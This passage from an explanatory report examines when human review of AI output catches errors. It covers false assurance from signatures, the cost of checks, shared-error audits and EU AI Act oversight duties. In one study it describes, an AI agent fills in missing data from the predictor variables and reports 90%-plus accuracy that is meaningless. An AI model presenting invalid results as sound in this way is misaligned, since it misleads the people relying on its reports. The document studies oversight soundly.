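The net-gain formula needs another term for this. Let *s* again be the share of sound work that the reviewer spoils, and suppose a spoiled draft does as much harm as an uncaught error. The check then costs an additional (1 − *e*) × *s* × *h*. If the specialist spoils one sound letter in a hundred, the gain at a 4% error rate falls from $15 to $5.40, and the loss at 0.5% grows from $2.50 to $12.45.

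This objection is serious for diagnosis, where doctors with AI did no better than AI alone in any of the trials that compared them. It also applies to the default judgments in Los Angeles, where law students added only about a point to the assistant's accuracy. It is much weaker when the reviewer compares a draft with a source. Someone who opens a cited case is unlikely to replace a correct description with a false one, and the eye doctors in Kyoto improved the AI's discharge documents by editing them. A meta-analysis of task performance also provides little evidence about *v*. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their 2026 estimates don't establish the effects on learning or on keeping a skill.

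In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI suggested an answer to the whole question and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. The 2026 update found better results when people and AI divided the work, but the comparison was not randomised, so the studies may have differed in other ways. If the finding is correct, an organisation whose AI is better at a task should give its staff a different part of the task instead of asking them to approve the AI's answer to the whole task.

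### Signatures that make others less careful

In 2022, the researcher Ben Green argued that governments require people to oversee algorithms without evidence that people can do it. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) revives his argument and quotes his warning that such rules create "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid responsibility for the harm.

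Nominal review can be worse than no review because it gives false assurance. Suppose that 40 faulty letters leave a hospital. If the letters are marked as unchecked, family doctors and pharmacists might read them carefully and catch 30% of the errors, so 28 would reach patients. If each letter has a specialist's signature, they might catch only 10%, so 36 would reach patients. These catch rates are invented, but the same effect occurred in *Withers*, where each lawyer's signature gave someone else a reason not to check.

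Wilson and colleagues also describe a legal incentive for this. Some rights under the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so an organisation has a reason to involve a person, even one who does nothing useful. Regulators know this, and Britain's data protection authority insists that human input be "meaningful".

Green's objection fits the withdrawn court orders well, since both judges could cite several levels of review that had never taken place. It also fits Cigna if the plaintiffs' account is right. It is a weaker argument against signatures in general. The court in *Withers* could fine four lawyers because they had signed, whereas nobody signed for the wrong essay scores in Massachusetts. The objection also has little force against the Swedish screening trial, which measured whether its radiologists were missing more cancers.

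Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, doubt that such measurement is possible for much of what AI now does. A face-matching system has an error rate because it either finds the right person or doesn't. But an AI-written police analysis can mislead through emphasis or omission even when every sentence is true, and there is no settled standard for scoring it. Relins and Birks want police forces to pause the operational use of general-purpose AI until better evidence exists. A similar problem affected the census of AI scribes, where the share of notes counted as faulty depended heavily on how strictly the researchers judged them. Still, many dangerous errors are easy to define, such as citing a case that doesn't exist or getting a patient's aspirin allergy wrong.

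### Checks that use up the time saved

If close review takes as long as doing the work, AI may seem pointless unless people check less. Suppose an AI draft saves $30 of a specialist's time per letter. If checking the draft costs $10, the hospital saves $20. If a proper check costs $35, the hospital loses $5 per letter unless it checks less or goes back to writing letters without AI. Managers who have already bought the software will be tempted to check less, but where errors can do serious harm, writing without AI is often the better choice.

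The objection holds for some of the clinical documents. Doctors in Kyoto took slightly longer over referral letters with a draft than without one, and opening the record would use up the 20 seconds saved on a patient's message. The objection fails for mammography and default judgments. The Swedish trial cut the number of readings by radiologists by almost half, and the Los Angeles assistant made reviewers faster and more accurate by directing them straight to the evidence.

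Reading the cited cases has always been part of a lawyer's job, so a firm that counts those hours as time saved is counting work it still owes its client.

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed how people make this trade-off. They gave 20 professionals an AI agent and half an hour to complete a task that a software company had used in hiring data scientists. Participants had to predict which employees would leave, but the instructions warned that the data didn't record who had left. Without guidance, the agent made up the missing information from some of the variables, then used the same variables to predict it, so its reported accuracy of 90% or more was meaningless. Of the 15 participants who produced a working model, 11 submitted one with this error.

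People who delegated more to the agent finished more of the task, but they were also more likely to hand in invalid work. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent's output. They finished less, so an employer who counted finished reports would have rated them as slow. People who stayed more involved also understood the work better afterwards. This is fairly direct evidence that the attention that catches errors also improves understanding. However, the study had 20 participants and no random assignment, so it can't prove that involvement was the cause.

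### What a useful check needs

Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026), in *When Does AI Augment Work?*, argue that oversight is meaningful only if the reviewer has the competence, time, information and authority to challenge the AI. A check can fail if the reviewer lacks any one of these. The local lawyer in Delaware could have refused to sign but had no time to read. The experts who rated teaching videos had time and had seen the videos, but nobody had asked them to correct the AI's ratings. A family doctor who receives a discharge summary has the authority to question it but doesn't have the conversation or record the AI used to write it.

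Wu and colleagues would delegate more to AI where people can easily inspect its output, correct its errors before they do serious harm, and limit the damage from a wrong decision. By these tests, machine scoring is a good candidate for delegation as long as pupils can get their essays rescored, but a worse one once the reporting window closes.

A reviewer also has to be right in cases where the AI is wrong. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals measure this before they start using a system. Clinicians diagnose a set of cases without seeing the AI's answers, the AI diagnoses the same cases, and experts mark both. Their invented example has 1,000 cases:

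| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

If the AI and the clinicians made errors independently, both would be wrong in about 7 cases. They are both wrong in 15, so the same cases tend to be hard for both. The AI makes 75 errors, and the clinicians' own diagnosis is right in 60 of those cases. They can therefore catch at most 80% of the AI's errors, and only if they keep their own diagnosis in all 60. A second product could have the same accuracy but make all 75 of its errors in cases that the clinicians also get wrong, and their review would then catch none of them.

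The audit is a good idea, but it needs a very large number of cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a system if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. By their calculation, a clinician and an AI with independent errors would pass this test with statistical confidence only 3% of the time in an audit of 1,000 cases, and 60% of the time with 20,000. Few hospitals could establish the correct diagnosis for 20,000 patients, and Amoei and colleagues know of none that has published such an audit. A smaller audit could still expose a system that mostly repeats the clinicians' mistakes. Hospitals would also have to repeat the audit with clinicians who can see the AI's answers, because clinicians may accept a wrong answer from the AI even when they know the right one.

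Good design can improve people's work without making them check it. Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, randomly assigned 800 people to prepare for a humanitarian negotiation from 15 documents in one of four ways. One group had no AI, and another had an ordinary chatbot. A third received an AI analysis arranged under headings that professional negotiators use. The fourth started with the same headings empty, and the AI filled them in as people asked questions.

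All three kinds of AI help led people to cover more of the important points, and the headings led to better coverage than the chatbot alone. People who started with empty headings asked about a wider range of issues than those who received the finished analysis, and found the work less tiring. But few people asked the AI to verify or challenge its analysis, and the headings did not help people cover the risks of a proposed deal any better. The participants were recruited online, so professional negotiators might be more suspicious. Still, an organisation that wants a check should make it a separate step with its own time, because people seldom look for errors in work that already seems complete.

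Finally, somebody has to count the errors that reviewers miss. Without that count, an organisation knows neither *e* nor *c*, and can't work out whether its check is worth $15 a letter or is losing money. The Swedish researchers waited two years for their count. A hospital could get a rough figure much sooner by planting errors and checking a random sample a second time.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

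Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes some of these conditions a legal duty for high-risk systems. Developers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

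High-risk systems include those that mark students' work, those that help judges research and apply the law, and those in many medical devices, but not drafting software for lawyers. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so they may not yet bind most of these systems.

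Article 14 sets no minimum time for a check and no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. A developer might comply by providing a clear display, a warning about over-reliance and a stop button, even if the overseer approves a hundred outputs in ten minutes. Regulators could close much of that gap by also asking for a study that plants errors in the outputs and measures how many the future reviewers catch at the speed the job will require.
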